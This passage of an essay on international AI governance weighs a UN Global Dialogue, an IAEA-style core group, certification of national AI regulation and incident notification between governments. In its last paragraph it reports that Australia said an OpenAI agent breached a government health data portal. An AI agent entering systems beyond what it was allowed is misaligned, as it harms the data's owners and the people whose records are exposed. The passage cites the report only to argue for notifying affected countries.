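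The Global Dialogue is harder to close. The General Assembly created it without a vote, and a government that dislikes it can only stay away or try to win over a majority. Trump, who told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, can't veto the New York session. But a forum can last for decades without doing much about catastrophic risk, and the Dialogue has yet to produce anything on the subject as specific as the G7's code.

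### A small core inside a large forum

Kahler's solution was to put the small group inside the large one, which is roughly how the International Atomic Energy Agency works. The outgoing board designates 13 of the new board's 35 members, chiefly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference of all member states elects the other 22. The countries with the most to inspect therefore always have seats but can't outvote the elected members.

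In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues drew on the anti-money-laundering club to propose an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met a common standard, rather than certifying individual companies. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified ones, and could deny them specialised chips. These restrictions resemble Nordhaus's penalty, and any country could end them by regulating its own developers. Tracing which imports AI had helped to make would be difficult, and the United States would have to accept a foreign body's judgement of its laws.

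A more modest version could start with existing bodies. The governments that host frontier developers, plus a few others with substantial testing capacity, such as Britain, would agree on test methods, exchange sensitive results and warn each other of incidents. They would report to the Global Dialogue every year and publish the conditions for joining. The founding text would limit the group to mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. Changing that limit would require every member's consent, so no single government could turn the group into a forum on exports. The larger forum would still cover development, rights and access, which most governments want to discuss.

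Countries outside a small safety club have good reasons to distrust it. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in Geneva that AI is too consequential to be "shaped by a few", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The nuclear and banking clubs both told poorer countries that the rules were for everyone's safety, then treated powerful countries more gently. Kenya's government could reasonably suspect that a safety club would one day refuse it chips for commercial reasons.

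Countries outside a club can also be the victims of an incident. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's article on the incident channel. Under the channel as Bessent described it, the United States and China would warn each other of a serious incident, but neither would have to notify Australia. A core group could address much of this problem by promising to notify any country whose systems an agent has entered, whether or not that country is a member. Notification would reveal little about how the model works, and the affected government could begin repairs before the members had agreed on anything else.
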